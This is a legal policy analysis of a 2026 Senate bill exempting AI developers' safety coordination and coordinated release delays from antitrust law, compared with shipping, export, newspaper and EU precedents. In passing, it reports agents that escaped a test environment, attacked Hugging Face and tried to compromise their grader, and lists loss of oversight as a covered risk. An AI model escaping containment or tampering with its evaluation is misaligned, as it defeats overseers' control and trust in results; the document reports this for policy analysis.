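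A purpose requirement is not enough by itself. The "sole purpose" clause in the Webb-Pomerene Act failed to prevent price-fixing because the permitted purpose, exporting, was itself commercial. The 2026 bill names a non-commercial purpose, but some covered risks, such as distillation, also threaten the developers' profits. Companies could honestly describe an agreement against distillation as a security measure even if they wanted it mainly to keep out cheaper competitors.

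Several limits failed because nobody had both the authority and a reason to apply them. State regulators did not have to examine insurers' agreements, and the Secretary of Agriculture had little to gain from a dispute with farmers. The 2026 bill improves on this by giving the power to seek an injunction to the Attorney General, whose department enforces antitrust law. It also lets private plaintiffs make the companies prove their defense in court, which is valuable because an administration that favored the agreement might not seek an injunction.

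Vague standards such as "undue price enhancement" made enforcement harder still. The bill's test for an injunction, whether the companies' actions are "reasonably likely" to increase covered risks overall, could cause the same problem. A judge would have to estimate the effect of a pause on several unrelated dangers, with no agreed method. A drafter could make the test easier to apply by requiring the developers to record, when they make the agreement, which danger they expect it to reduce and what would show that they were wrong.

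An exemption meant to help small companies also needs provisions that serve that purpose. Congress wanted the Webb-Pomerene Act to help small exporters but did not limit it to them, and larger firms used it more than small ones did. If lawmakers want startups to benefit from an AI safe harbor, they could require protected groups to admit any developer that meets stated security conditions.

Finally, these exemptions proved hard to revisit. Congress has never amended the Capper-Volstead Act, and took 76 years to withdraw the insurance exemption from health insurers. With an expiry date, Congress would have had to vote to keep the exemptions.

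### Limits of the comparison with AI

The older exemptions are most relevant to coordinated delay, which is closer to those cases because it directly restricts what customers can buy. A drafter can learn little from the experience of insurers and farmers about the danger of letting two developers exchange a description of a software flaw.

Congress exempted farmers and exporters largely to raise their incomes, so higher prices for farm products or exports could count as success. An AI pause, by contrast, should cost developers money, at least in the short run. If a supposed safety agreement makes its members more profitable, for example by letting them all cut spending on new models at once, that is a reason to suspect a cartel, though not proof of one.

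The number of companies matters too. Thousands of farmers have trouble keeping to a common limit on output, whereas a few AI developers could watch one another closely. That would make both a genuine pause and a disguised cartel easier to maintain.

Foreign law also complicates an exemption for AI developers, a problem that insurers and farmers seldom faced. Levenstein and Suslow describe how other governments objected to export cartels and how the European Union and many of its members dropped their own exemptions. An American statute cannot stop a foreign authority from challenging an agreement that harms customers in its territory. Since the leading developers sell worldwide, an agreed delay that was lawful in the United States could still expose them to investigation in Europe.

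The usual measures of harm would also work poorly for an agreement to delay a model's release. Economists could judge the older exemptions by premiums, freight rates and export prices, but a delay might harm customers by making them wait longer for a better model, even if the price stayed the same. The benefit would be an accident that never happened. To assess the agreement afterward, a reviewer would need to know how long each model was ready before its release, and what the developers fixed and whether outsiders released something similar during that time.

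## Defining which agreements and which risks are covered

Broad wording let insurers and exporters use their exemptions in ways Congress had not planned. An AI statute can limit that danger by defining the risk companies must be addressing, the conduct they may engage in, and the purpose they must have. The 2026 bill combines a closed list of risks with two loosely worded kinds of conduct and a strict purpose test. Courts would therefore have to rely heavily on purpose, which is the hardest of the three to judge.

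### The six covered risks

The U.S. Senate text defines a covered risk as the "potential" for AI to do, or suffer, one of six things at any stage from development to release. "Potential" sets no minimum probability, so the qualifiers in each item set the limits. The examples in this table are illustrations, not decided cases.

| Covered risk | Main qualifier | Probably inside this item | Probably outside this item |
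|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran | It poses a "significant threat" to national security | An intelligence service copies a model that can break into software on its own | A state-owned company copies a translation model |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | AI would "substantially facilitate" their development or deployment | A model guides a novice through making a pathogen | A model repeats a textbook's account of how viruses spread |
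| Disruption of critical infrastructure | It is "reasonably likely" to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety | A model can shut down a regional power grid | A model causes a short outage at one office |
| Loss of oversight or control | AI would "substantially reduce" the ability of someone with authority over it to monitor, restrict or stop it | Agents escape a test environment and hide what they are doing | A chatbot ignores a request for a shorter answer |
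| Autonomous improvement of AI | It creates a "substantial risk" of one of the harms above | A system builds a successor that its developer cannot monitor | A program tunes itself to run faster |
| Vulnerability to unauthorized access | The access creates a "substantial risk" of one of the harms above, or benefits a listed nation | Criminals could steal a model that can help make weapons | An employee borrows a colleague's password to draft a letter |

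The bill does not define "substantially facilitate", and the phrase needs a baseline. A new model that explains how to grow a pathogen may help a novice much more than a library would, but hardly more than a rival model that anyone can already download. If a court compared the two models, it might find no covered risk, and developers that had delayed the new model would lose their protection. A drafter could prevent this by requiring a comparison with public sources other than AI models.

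"Offensive cyber weapon" is undefined too. A model that finds software flaws can help the software's owner or an attacker. Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos to strengthen their defenses, but Just Security notes that a broader release would have increased the risk of misuse. Many advanced models can analyze code, so developers could describe a large share of their products as potential cyber weapons.

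The bill also leaves "critical infrastructure" undefined. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that section 1706 of the House's defense bill would add a definition to the 2015 cybersecurity act, and the 2026 bill could refer to it. But the 2026 bill already takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from that act, which Congress has extended only to 11 December 2026. Writing out all three definitions in the 2026 bill would prevent a dispute about their meaning if the act lapsed.

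The item on loss of control is probably the broadest, because it protects the authority of developers, users, auditors and government agencies. The July attack on Hugging Face fits it well. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

The same item may also cover the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. A developer that publishes one can no longer monitor or disable every copy. If a court treated this as a reduction in control, companies that sell closed models could agree never to publish their weights, which would also benefit them commercially. The counterargument is that the item concerns what an AI system may do, whereas publication is the developer's own decision. A drafter should state explicitly whether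 the item covers open-weight releases, since open-weight models are an important source of competition.

Amodei's argument for slowing down rests partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In Holland & Knight's summary, he argues that this is shortening the time between model generations and that safety research is not keeping pace. The bill does not treat speed as a covered risk, so developers would have to connect the self-improvement to a substantial risk of a listed harm, such as a successor model escaping their control.

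### Risks outside the list

The list omits fraud, child sexual abuse material, discrimination, invasions of privacy and job losses. Senator Banks's office (2026) presents the bill as a response to "defined national security risks", which probably explains the omissions.

Ordinary antitrust law still applies to agreements about risks the bill does not list. This matters most when developers agree to delay a release. For example, the bill would not protect several developers who agreed to hold back an image generator until they could stop it from producing abuse material.

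Adding child safety to the exemption for information sharing would do little harm to competition, because a company can describe how users obtain illegal images without revealing its commercial plans. Job losses are a poor basis for any exemption that covers agreements to delay releases. Almost every capable model could replace some human work, so developers could use job losses to justify delaying almost any product.

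### Information, assistance and delay

The bill protects exchanges of information or assistance, and it protects coordinated delays if the Justice Department is notified first. Assistance includes hardware and staff, so a developer could lend a rival computing power for safety tests as well as warn it about a flaw.

The delay provision lists seven activities that companies may limit: release, deployment, use, development, training, testing and evaluation. Testing and evaluation can themselves be risky, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation. The bill also covers "otherwise limiting" these activities, which could include capping a model's capabilities or restricting who may use it. It could also include a permanent ban, because the bill sets no maximum duration.

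The bill also does not confine the limits to the parties' own models. Two developers and a cloud company could agree not to rent computers to a third developer, then argue that they were limiting the training of dangerous AI. The purpose test might defeat this argument, but adding the words "their own" would rule it out.

Other useful agreements do not clearly fit either provision. If developers agree to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety research, they are not exchanging information or assistance, and they may not be limiting their models either. A joint promise to admit outside evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, raises the same difficulty. A drafter could cover both by adding agreements on minimum safety measures to the protected activities.

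The House Rules Committee text of the June 2026 amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" to delay or limit AI, but it did not mention any resulting agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so developers might have planned a pause lawfully and then broken the law by agreeing to it. A sympathetic court could have inferred that the agreement was protected too, because there is little point in planning an illegal pause, but the companies could not have counted on that.

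The July text closes this gap by protecting companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements", but it may have opened a smaller one for exchanges of information. To verify a delay, companies might have to compare records of the computing power they use for training. The June amendment expressly covered exchanges made to coordinate a delay. Under the July text, the companies would have to argue that comparing records is part of coordinating, or that the records are information "relating to" a covered risk. A court would probably accept one of these arguments, but a clause covering exchanges needed to plan or verify a delay would remove the doubt.

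### "Exclusive purpose" and the lagging firm

Both provisions require companies to act for the exclusive purpose of dealing with covered risks, but the bill's definition of that phrase allows other purposes that account for no more than "an insubstantial part of the relevant action". The June amendment applied this limit to the use of the information or assistance instead, which suited exchanges but would have made little sense for an agreement to delay. Neither text explains how much is insubstantial.

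The test is hardest to apply to coordinated delay, which usually helps one of the parties. Suppose one developer's model will be ready in March and a rival's in June. Tests suggest both models could help someone make a biological weapon, so the developers agree to release neither before September. The leader loses its head start and six months of sales, while the rival loses three months of sales. An agreement to stop all training would instead tend to preserve the leader's advantage.

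The lagging firm can probably still meet the test, because the exemption in the bill depends on the purpose of the action, not on who benefits from it. If a competitive benefit were enough to defeat the exemption, the delay provision would protect very few agreements. The words "part of the relevant action" also suggest that a court should look at the terms of the agreement as well as the executives' motives. A delay until September serves the permitted purpose throughout if the safety work will take that long, but if the work will take only until July, the last two months need another explanation.

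Evidence of motive could still defeat the lagging firm's claim to protection. An internal message welcoming the chance to catch up would be damaging, especially if the firm had asked for a longer delay than its safety staff wanted. Each firm has to prove the purpose of its own actions, so the lagging firm might lose its protection while the leader kept it.

The bill does not make clear whether the leader would remain protected if its partner had an improper motive. A careful company cannot read its rivals' internal messages, so this uncertainty could discourage it from joining any agreement. A drafter could let a company keep its protection unless it knew or should have known of its partner's improper motive.

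The statute could also set an objective test, requiring a delay to be no longer or broader than the named risk reasonably requires. This would help because judges would find it easier to compare a delay with a testing schedule than to decide how much of a company's motive was commercial. Felstead's proposed exception for pauses is already partly objective, since it would protect only restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing a risk.

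### Whether to cover delay at all

A drafter could avoid most of these problems by protecting only information and assistance, as the Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft did. Such a statute would stay close to its model, the 2015 cybersecurity act.

An information-only statute would also be easier to defend in Congress. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson accused AI companies that want an exemption of "asking for barriers to entry". Exchanging warnings creates no obvious barrier, at least if smaller developers can take part. The same article describes the 2026 bill only as an exemption for sharing information. If lawmakers share that impression, the bill's delay provision could endanger the whole bill once they notice it.

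The argument for covering agreements to delay is that sharing information does not by itself remove the pressure to hurry. A developer may learn from a competitor that both their models have a dangerous capability, but it will still lose customers if it alone holds back. Anthropic made a similar point in the essay that Felstead discusses, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted.

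Both uses that Schnabel and Crane describe, releasing models to trusted partners first and giving the government more time to review them, depend on joint limits. Officials reportedly considered a 90-day review before requesting 30 days. After the attack on Hugging Face, the companies might also want government evaluations earlier in development.

These examples support a narrower provision than the one in the bill. They concern who gets a model first and how long the government has to examine it, and none requires a general halt to training. A statute could therefore protect agreed limits on release and deployment, but not limits on development or training. A court could assess a delayed release more easily than a limit on training, because there would usually be a finished model and a planned release date.

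This compromise would not satisfy Anthropic, which wants the option to slow development itself. It also would not address models that are dangerous before release. That concern has some merit because about 95 percent of the agents in the July attack were running an internal OpenAI research model.

A statute that covers only information sharing is hard to justify on legal grounds, because information sharing is the conduct that least needs protection. If Congress also covers agreements to delay, it should use a different list of risks for each activity, whereas the 2026 bill uses the same list for both. Companies should be free to exchange warnings about every risk on the bill's list. Agreements to delay could be limited to weapons, loss of control and autonomous improvement, and to cases in which a test or an accident has revealed a specific danger.

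### Distillation

Distillation is hard to fit into the bill's definitions because it can both endanger the public and cost a developer money. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes it as theft that lets a competitor clone a model's capabilities "at a fraction of the cost". Anthropic alone traced more than 16 million exchanges to fraudulent accounts run by Chinese labs. A developer would want to prevent distillation even if the copied model were harmless.

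The security concern is still real. Just Security explains that a model's safeguards do not reliably carry over to a distilled copy. Chinese labs release their copies as open-weight models, and users can cheaply remove any remaining safeguards. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped shrink that lead to between four and six months.

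The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found a similar change in cyber capabilities. Open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones in 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. This comparison does not show how much of the change was due to distillation.

An agreement to prevent distillation by a listed nation should pass the purpose test fairly easily. The bill names such distillation as a covered risk if it significantly threatens national security, so preventing it is a permitted purpose, and the revenue developers protect is a side effect. Developers would have a weaker case if their agreement went further than security required, for example by blocking every customer building a competing product.

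The bill may not cover private Chinese companies, because it applies only to listed nations and entities that they own, control or direct. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing its own Kimi K3. Developers that wanted to respond together might have to prove that the Chinese state controlled or directed Moonshot. If Congress wants to cover private companies from the listed nations, the definition should explicitly include them.

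Without that change, the developers would have to rely on the item for unauthorized access, which is too broad. Access that benefits a listed nation, or an entity it controls, counts as a covered risk even if it poses no threat to national security. Competing developers could therefore act together against a state-owned company that was copying a harmless translation model, and the main effect would be to protect their sales. Requiring a significant threat for unauthorized access, as the item on foreign theft does, would solve this problem.

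Developers also have some control over what counts as "unauthorized", because they write their own terms of service. If those terms forbid training another model on a model's answers, an American university that trains one this way may be gaining unauthorized access. The bill would require a substantial risk of a listed harm in that case, but developers could argue that any copy of a powerful model creates such a risk. A drafter could exclude research and ordinary competition unless the copy would have a specified dangerous capability.

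How companies respond to distillation needs limits too. The information provision does not permit boycotts, so companies that agreed to block the same accounts would probably need the delay provision's protection for "limiting" use. It would be safer to let them share the evidence and leave each company to decide whom to block.

A joint policy of releasing models only to trusted partners affects many more people, because it excludes honest customers as well as distillers. Critics have already objected to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium whose members have exclusive access to a preview of the Mythos model, which they use to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an analysis in ProMarket argued that this arrangement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act and that AI companies have often overstated security risks to justify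 restricting access.

If several developers chose their trusted partners together, the chosen companies would gain an advantage over their own competitors. A plaintiff could argue that providing this advantage was a substantial part of the agreement's purpose. The developers would have a better answer if they admitted every company that met neutral security criteria.

### Other ways to set the scope

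The 2026 bill fixes the list of risks but leaves the covered conduct fairly open. A closed list of acts would give lawyers more certainty. Felstead's survey of possible collaborations could be a starting point, since it includes joint safety testing, incident reports, exchanges of safety methods, pooled computing power, joint model development, pauses and common standards. But a closed list can miss new needs. For example, a list of only these items would not clearly cover joint action against distillers.

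A general standard, such as "reasonable cooperation to reduce serious AI risks", would adapt more easily but would leave lawyers almost as uncertain as they are now. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does most of its harm by leading companies to narrow, delay or abandon collaborations. A vague exemption would prevent little of that harm, and a less cautious company could use it to defend an agreement that Congress never meant to protect.

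Congress could also write a core list and let an agency add to it through public rulemaking. This would address a warning from an expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel that a statute could codify rules that technology then makes obsolete. But the FTC's 1924 letter to silver producers shows how far an agency can widen an exemption without a vote in Congress. The agency should therefore be able to add risks only for information sharing, and any new ground for delay should require Congress to amend the statute.

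Section 708 of the Defense Production Act covers agreements case by case. The Attorney General must find that an agreement is necessary for a national-defense objective and that no less restrictive alternative could reasonably achieve that objective. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that President Trump has authorized the exemption for munitions and nuclear energy in his second term. A finding of necessity is a better check on a delay than a company's account of its own motives. However, courts have published no decisions on the limits of the protection, and a separate finding for every urgent warning would be impractical.

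Finally, a statute can limit who may participate. The 2026 bill has no size or capability threshold, and the word "frontier" appears only in its long title. Antitrust safe harbors often depend on market share. According to aicentral, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a 25 percent threshold for research collaboration. A cap that disqualified larger groups would protect smaller developers but might exclude the companies whose models are most dangerous.

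If only companies with highly capable models could agree on a delay, makers of ordinary software could not misuse the exemption, but a few large developers would make decisions that affected everyone else. As aicentral also points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it. The minimum capability threshold should therefore apply to the models that an agreement may restrict, not to the companies that may join, and someone other than the parties should set it.

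## Choosing between notice, certification and prior approval

Even a careful definition of covered agreements leaves open who decides whether a particular agreement qualifies. The companies can decide for themselves and defend that decision later in court, or they can submit the agreement to an official first. The procedures in existing laws differ in speed, the test the official applies and what happens if the official never answers.

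### Written notice under the 2026 bill

The 2026 U.S. Senate bill requires developers to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice before they begin a coordinated delay. The notice must describe the covered risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no waiting period and requires no approval, so developers could stop work the same day they send the notice.

The notice informs the government but gives the developers little certainty, because silence from the Division has no legal effect. If a customer sues two years later, the developers must still prove good faith and exclusive purpose, and they cannot cite any official finding in their favor.

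The bill also requires very little information in the notice, which does not have to include the agreement itself or any evidence of the risk. "Scope" probably includes the planned length of the delay, but the bill does not say so. It also does not clearly require a second notice if a two-week delay grows to six months.

It is also unclear whether failed negotiations are protected. Developers must file before the delay starts, not before they begin discussing it, so if the talks fail, they have no delay to report. The risk is modest because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, but a plaintiff could still argue that the developers had exchanged their release plans. Letting developers file a short notice when talks begin would solve the problem.

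The June 2026 amendment required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General. A second recipient is useful if the Department of Justice is reluctant to examine an agreement that the White House supports. But the House Rules Committee text set no deadline for either agency to end the exemption, and it left unclear whether ending it would also remove protection for what the companies had already done.

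### Filing with a waiting period under the Shipping Act

Ocean carriers share ships and coordinate routes under agreements that they file with the Federal Maritime Commission, an independent agency. Once a filed agreement takes effect, the antitrust laws do not apply to it. The U.S. Code's *Content requirements* and the section after it set the timetable:

1. Within seven days of the filing, the Commission sends a notice to the *Federal Register* and invites comments.
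2. The agreement takes effect 45 days after filing or 30 days after publication, whichever is later.
3. If the Commission requests more information before then, a new period of 45 days begins when it has received the answers.
4. The Commission can shorten the wait at the carriers' request, but not to less than 14 days after publication.

An agreement therefore takes effect if the Commission does nothing. The Commission can reject a filing that lacks the required content, but it must go to a federal court to stop an agreement because of its likely effect on competition. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief sought by complainants* and the section that follows, the test is whether a reduction in competition is likely to cause an unreasonable loss of service or an unreasonable increase in cost. A 2018 amendment added a second ground, harm to competition in buying certain services. The Commission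 bears the burden of proof, and it can sue at any time, even after the agreement has taken effect. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations*, an agreement stays in force while the Commission investigates unless a court intervenes.

The U.S. Code's *Exemption from antitrust laws* also provides that a decision to remove carriers' immunity does not apply retroactively. The same rule would suit AI developers, who cannot recover sales lost during a delay and should not also face damages because an official later withdrew their immunity.

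The earlier shipping law was much stricter. According to a court decision on FindLaw, agreements were unlawful until the Commission approved them, and it could reject any that it found detrimental to commerce or the public interest. Under the current law, the government has to act to stop an agreement.

The caseload is manageable. The Federal Maritime Commission's *64th Annual Report* (2026) counts 380 agreements on file at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, most of them simple arrangements to share space on ships. The Commission concentrates on the largest groups, called alliances, which must submit minutes of their meetings and data on capacity, cargo volumes, revenue, and canceled or delayed sailings. Its staff also meet with each alliance twice a year.

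This continuing supervision is probably a more useful model for drafting an AI safe harbor than the initial review. The Federal Maritime Commission watches for carriers that restrict capacity to raise rates, which is close to the main worry about coordinated delay in AI. For 2025, the Ocean Alliance sent the Commission nearly 100 notices of canceled sailings, while the rival Gemini alliance sent four. The difference does not prove wrongdoing, and the Commission attributes the general increase largely to tariffs and overcapacity, but staff can use the notices to decide what to examine. A reviewer of AI agreements could ask for similar records of when each model was ready and how the safety work was progressing.

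The Shipping Act is also a model for what a filing should contain. An agreement to form a conference, a group of carriers with a common tariff, must state its purpose, admit any willing carrier on equal terms and let members leave on reasonable notice without penalty. If the 2026 bill had a similar list, the Antitrust Division could return an incomplete notice without judging the danger.

The Shipping Act's test would not work well for a coordinated delay by AI developers. Carriers' agreements may improve service by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty, whereas a delay reduces service on purpose. An official applying the test would have to decide what made that reduction reasonable, and the Act's only criteria are service, cost and competition.

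### Export trade certificates

Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, exporters can obtain a ruling before they act. The Secretary of Commerce issues a certificate if the Attorney General agrees. The U.S. Code's *Export trade promotion duties of Secretary of Commerce* and the sections after it require the exporter to show four things:

- The conduct will not substantially reduce competition inside the United States or substantially restrain a competitor's exports.
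- It will not unreasonably affect American prices for the same kind of goods or services.
- It will not involve unfair methods of competition against other exporters.
- The goods or services are not likely to end up on sale in the United States.

The Secretary must publish a notice of the application within ten days of receiving it and decide within 90 days. An exporter with a special need can ask for a faster decision, but the Secretary cannot issue the certificate until 30 days after publishing the notice. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the exporter does not receive a certificate automatically and remains unprotected.

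An exporter whose application is refused receives reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Anyone harmed by the decision, whether a refused applicant or a competitor who objects to a grant, has 30 days to sue. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review; admissibility* prevents a plaintiff from using a refusal as evidence in an antitrust case. Without this rule, cautious companies might not apply, for fear that a refusal would help someone sue them.

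The certificate system also allows for changes after approval. Holders must promptly report relevant changes, and if the Secretary approves an amendment, it applies from the date of the request. Holders must also file an annual report, and the Department of Commerce can revoke the certificate of any holder that does not. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the beginning.

Exporters were slow to use the program. Only 61 export trading companies had received antitrust certificates by March 1986, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (1986). Later testimony by GAO (1986) explained that the process was new and many applications involved no antitrust problem. The Department of Commerce's *Export Trading Company* page now puts the total at more than 2,000 companies. The number of reviews is probably much smaller, because one certificate can cover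 an association's members.

Those early applications suggest that companies will seek official reassurance for conduct that hardly needs it. An AI program open to every safety project could fill with routine testing agreements while harder cases waited. The four conditions would also exclude nearly any effective delay by leading developers, because such a delay would reduce competition inside the United States. A drafter could borrow the deadlines, the duty to report changes and the treatment of refusals, but would need a different test.

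### Prior approval for medicines and newspapers

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 has a faster form of prior approval. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring companies together to discuss the development and supply of vaccines and other medical products for an emergency. The Secretary then sends any written agreement to the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC. The Attorney General must consult the FTC and decide within 15 business days, but can take up to ten more. The Attorney General denies the exemption if the agreement would have a substantial anticompetitive effect that is not reasonably necessary to make the product available. The companies have no exemption until the Attorney General grants one, even if the deadline passes.

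This law is the closest American precedent for an AI delay because it combines a short deadline with a test of necessity. It also separates two kinds of expertise, with a health official organizing the work and the antitrust authorities judging the restriction. But it deals with companies that want to supply a medicine sooner, whereas the benefit of a coordinated delay is an avoided accident, which is much harder to verify in five weeks. Fast review is also possible outside this law. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Department of Justice promised to answer urgent requests for business review letters within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

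The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 lets two newspapers in the same city combine their business operations, including setting advertising prices, while keeping separate newsrooms. A new arrangement has no protection until the Attorney General consents in writing, and the act sets no deadline for that decision. To consent, the Attorney General must find that no more than one of the papers is financially healthy and that the arrangement serves the act's purpose of preserving independent editorial voices.

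The two Detroit dailies applied in 1986. An administrative law judge recommended refusal, but Attorney General Edwin Meese approved the arrangement in 1988. Opponents sued, and the approval stood when the U.S. Supreme Court divided evenly in November 1989, about three and a half years after the application. Meese may have had good reasons, but letting one political appointee reject an administrative law judge's recommendation invites suspicion, particularly when the applicants are newspapers that report on the government.

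The Detroit case also suggests that applicants can influence the test they have to meet. Both papers had kept prices low while they fought for dominance, and critics argued that the prospect of a lawful combination made them more willing to accept losses. Similarly, if AI developers have to show that a model is dangerous, they could choose the evaluation that produces the most alarming result. The reviewer should therefore be able to run its own tests.

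### Australia's authorization process

In Australia, companies can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), an independent regulator, to authorize an agreement that competition law might otherwise prohibit. For agreements between competitors, the ACCC considers whether the likely benefit to the public outweighs the likely harm. This test is broader than the American rule of reason because the public benefit does not have to be a benefit to competition, so safety could count directly.

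The ACCC has six months to decide and can sometimes extend that by up to another six. It consults the public and publishes a draft decision. If the deadline passes without a decision on such an agreement, the law treats the application as granted. Dissatisfied parties can appeal to a specialized tribunal.

Six months is too long for an emergency, so the ACCC can grant interim authorization while it considers the case. In March 2020, it took only days to let Australia's supermarkets work together to keep food and other essentials in stores during Covid-19, though not to agree on retail prices. The ACCC could examine the arrangement properly afterward and withdraw the interim authorization if it no longer seemed justified.

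An AI statute could use the same sequence. A developer that has found a serious danger needs protection quickly, but the government can decide later whether a six-month pause is necessary. Interim permission may itself cause harm, however. Supermarkets could resume competing when their permission ended, but if the reviewer rejects an AI agreement in June, a customer who wanted the model in March has already gone three months without it.

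### How review overwhelmed the European Commission

The European Union's first competition regulation, adopted in 1962, gave the European Commission sole power to exempt restrictive agreements whose benefits outweighed their harm. Companies generally had to notify the Commission of an agreement for it to qualify. Notification protected them from fines while they waited for a decision, so lawyers had good reason to submit harmless agreements along with doubtful ones.

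The Commission received tens of thousands of notifications within a few years. It could issue only a few formal decisions each year, and it closed most other cases with "comfort letters," which stated its view informally but did not bind national courts. After going through an official procedure, companies often had little more certainty than an American business review letter provides. The reviews also occupied officials who could have been looking for secret cartels, which were not notified.

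The EU abolished its notification system on 1 May 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements and defend them if challenged. This experience is a good argument against requiring notice of every safety exchange, but it matters less for coordinated delay, because few companies build the most capable models and even an active group would probably agree on only a handful of delays a year.

The volume of notices could grow if joint action against distillation counted as a delay, as it might under the 2026 bill. Developers that had to file before blocking each suspicious account might file hundreds. They should be able to file a standing procedure once and report its results periodically.

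### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Speed | Certainty for companies | Expertise | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice under the 2026 bill | Immediate | Low, because they must still prove their defense | No technical review before the delay | Low at the start, but officials can choose whether to sue |
| Shipping Act filing | Usually at least 45 days | High once effective, though the agency can sue later | High, because one agency specializes in the industry | Moderate, because blocking an agreement requires a court |
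| Export certificate | Up to 90 days | High for the conduct described | Trade and antitrust | Moderate, because two departments must agree |
| Pandemic law | 15 to 25 business days | High after approval | Health and antitrust | High, because political appointees decide |
| Newspaper consent | No deadline | High after consent, none before | Antitrust and newspaper finances | High, because one official decides |
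| Australian authorization | Up to 12 months, with interim decisions in days | High while it lasts | General competition policy | Lower, because the regulator is independent |
| EU notification before 2004 | Often years | Low without a formal decision | General competition policy | Moderate |

Certainty depends more on whether the law gives an official's answer, or the lack of one, a definite effect than on how demanding the procedure is. The EU's former procedure required a full application and usually ended in an informal letter, while shipping carriers can rely on an agreement that took effect because nobody objected.

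Political pressure is harder to remove. A government that wants faster AI development could refuse a justified delay, and one close to the leading developers could approve a delay that mainly protected them. Simple notice only moves the pressure to the decision whether to seek an injunction. Private suits then limit favoritism toward the companies, but they don't help developers whose justified agreement the government challenges. Requiring written reasons and allowing court review would help with both problems.

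### Who could judge the technical claim

Antitrust lawyers can judge how a delay affects customers, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or how long a fix will take. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey wrote that weighing competitive harm against other benefits is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". Felstead wants a "reviewable" process for pauses but does not specify who would conduct the review.

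The obvious candidate to advise the Antitrust Division on technical questions is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The center, called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has worked with developers under voluntary agreements. It could tell the Division whether the evidence supports the claimed danger, whether similar models are already available and whether the proposed safety work plausibly needs the time requested.

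The Center has weaknesses as a judge. It depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models, so it may hesitate to contradict them. It also belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and its priorities can change with a new administration. The Secretary of Agriculture has been reluctant to act against farm cooperatives, which suggests that an official who works closely with the industry should not make the whole decision alone.

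Dividing the decision would reduce this problem. The Center could make a written finding about the risk and the time needed, and the Antitrust Division could decide whether a less restrictive agreement would be enough. Export certificates already require the Department of Commerce and the Attorney General to agree. The statute should require applicants to give the Center their test results and access to the models, and should allow the Center to consult outside scientists who have no financial interest in the outcome.

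Congress would also have to instruct officials to consider safety. Otherwise, officials reviewing an agreed delay might follow *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* and consider only competition.

### A tiered procedure

The 2026 bill already has two tiers, since it requires notice for coordinated delay but not for information exchange. Exempting information exchange from notice is sensible because a researcher who finds a flaw in a competitor's model should not have to wait for a filing, and officials would learn little from thousands of technical messages.

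Companies could still keep records. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) required carriers to keep agreements exempt from filing and make them available for inspection until three years after they ended. A similar rule for AI would let investigators check later whether a series of security calls had also covered release dates. For informal exchanges, a short log of participants, subject and purpose would be enough.

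A middle tier could cover joint testing and standards that do not restrict releases. The shipping rules offer a precedent in their lighter treatment of agreements with low market shares. A commenter quoted in the Federal Register's *Ocean Common Carrier and Marine Terminal Operator Agreements* (2004) argued that removing the 45-day waiting period would not weaken oversight, since carriers would still have to file and obey the act. Developers could likewise file a testing agreement and begin at once. But for AI, lighter treatment should depend on the kind of agreement rather than on market share.

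Coordinated delay needs more than notice, but an ordinary review would take too long. Suppose a test reveals a serious danger in one model and a competitor plans to release a similar one in ten days. Even a review on the shortened shipping timetable would take longer than ten days. Meanwhile, each developer could lawfully decide on its own to delay its release, but neither could rely on the other to do so, and a plaintiff might claim that they had already agreed to delay.

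Provisional protection would cover this period. One workable version has three steps:

1. The developers file the agreement, the test results and a planned end date, and receive protection immediately for up to 30 days.
2. During those 30 days, the Center reports on the danger and the Antitrust Division approves, modifies or rejects the agreement, with written reasons.
3. An approved delay continues until the date in the decision. A rejected delay must stop, but the developers keep their protection for the days before the rejection unless they misled the government.

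The 30-day period is a judgment, since no precedent establishes it. It is close to the pandemic law's upper limit and much shorter than the 90 days for an export certificate. Developers should get only one provisional period for the same danger, because otherwise they could file again every month and never face a decision.

The hardest choice is whether the agency's failure to decide by the deadline should count as approval or refusal. For a long delay, refusal is the better default because customers should not lose a product for months over a claim no one has examined. Automatic approval would also let an administration allow a long pause without having to defend it publicly. The risk of automatic refusal is that an understaffed office could end a necessary delay by missing the deadline. In that case, the developers could ask a court to order a prompt decision, and each could still hold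 back its own model while it waited.

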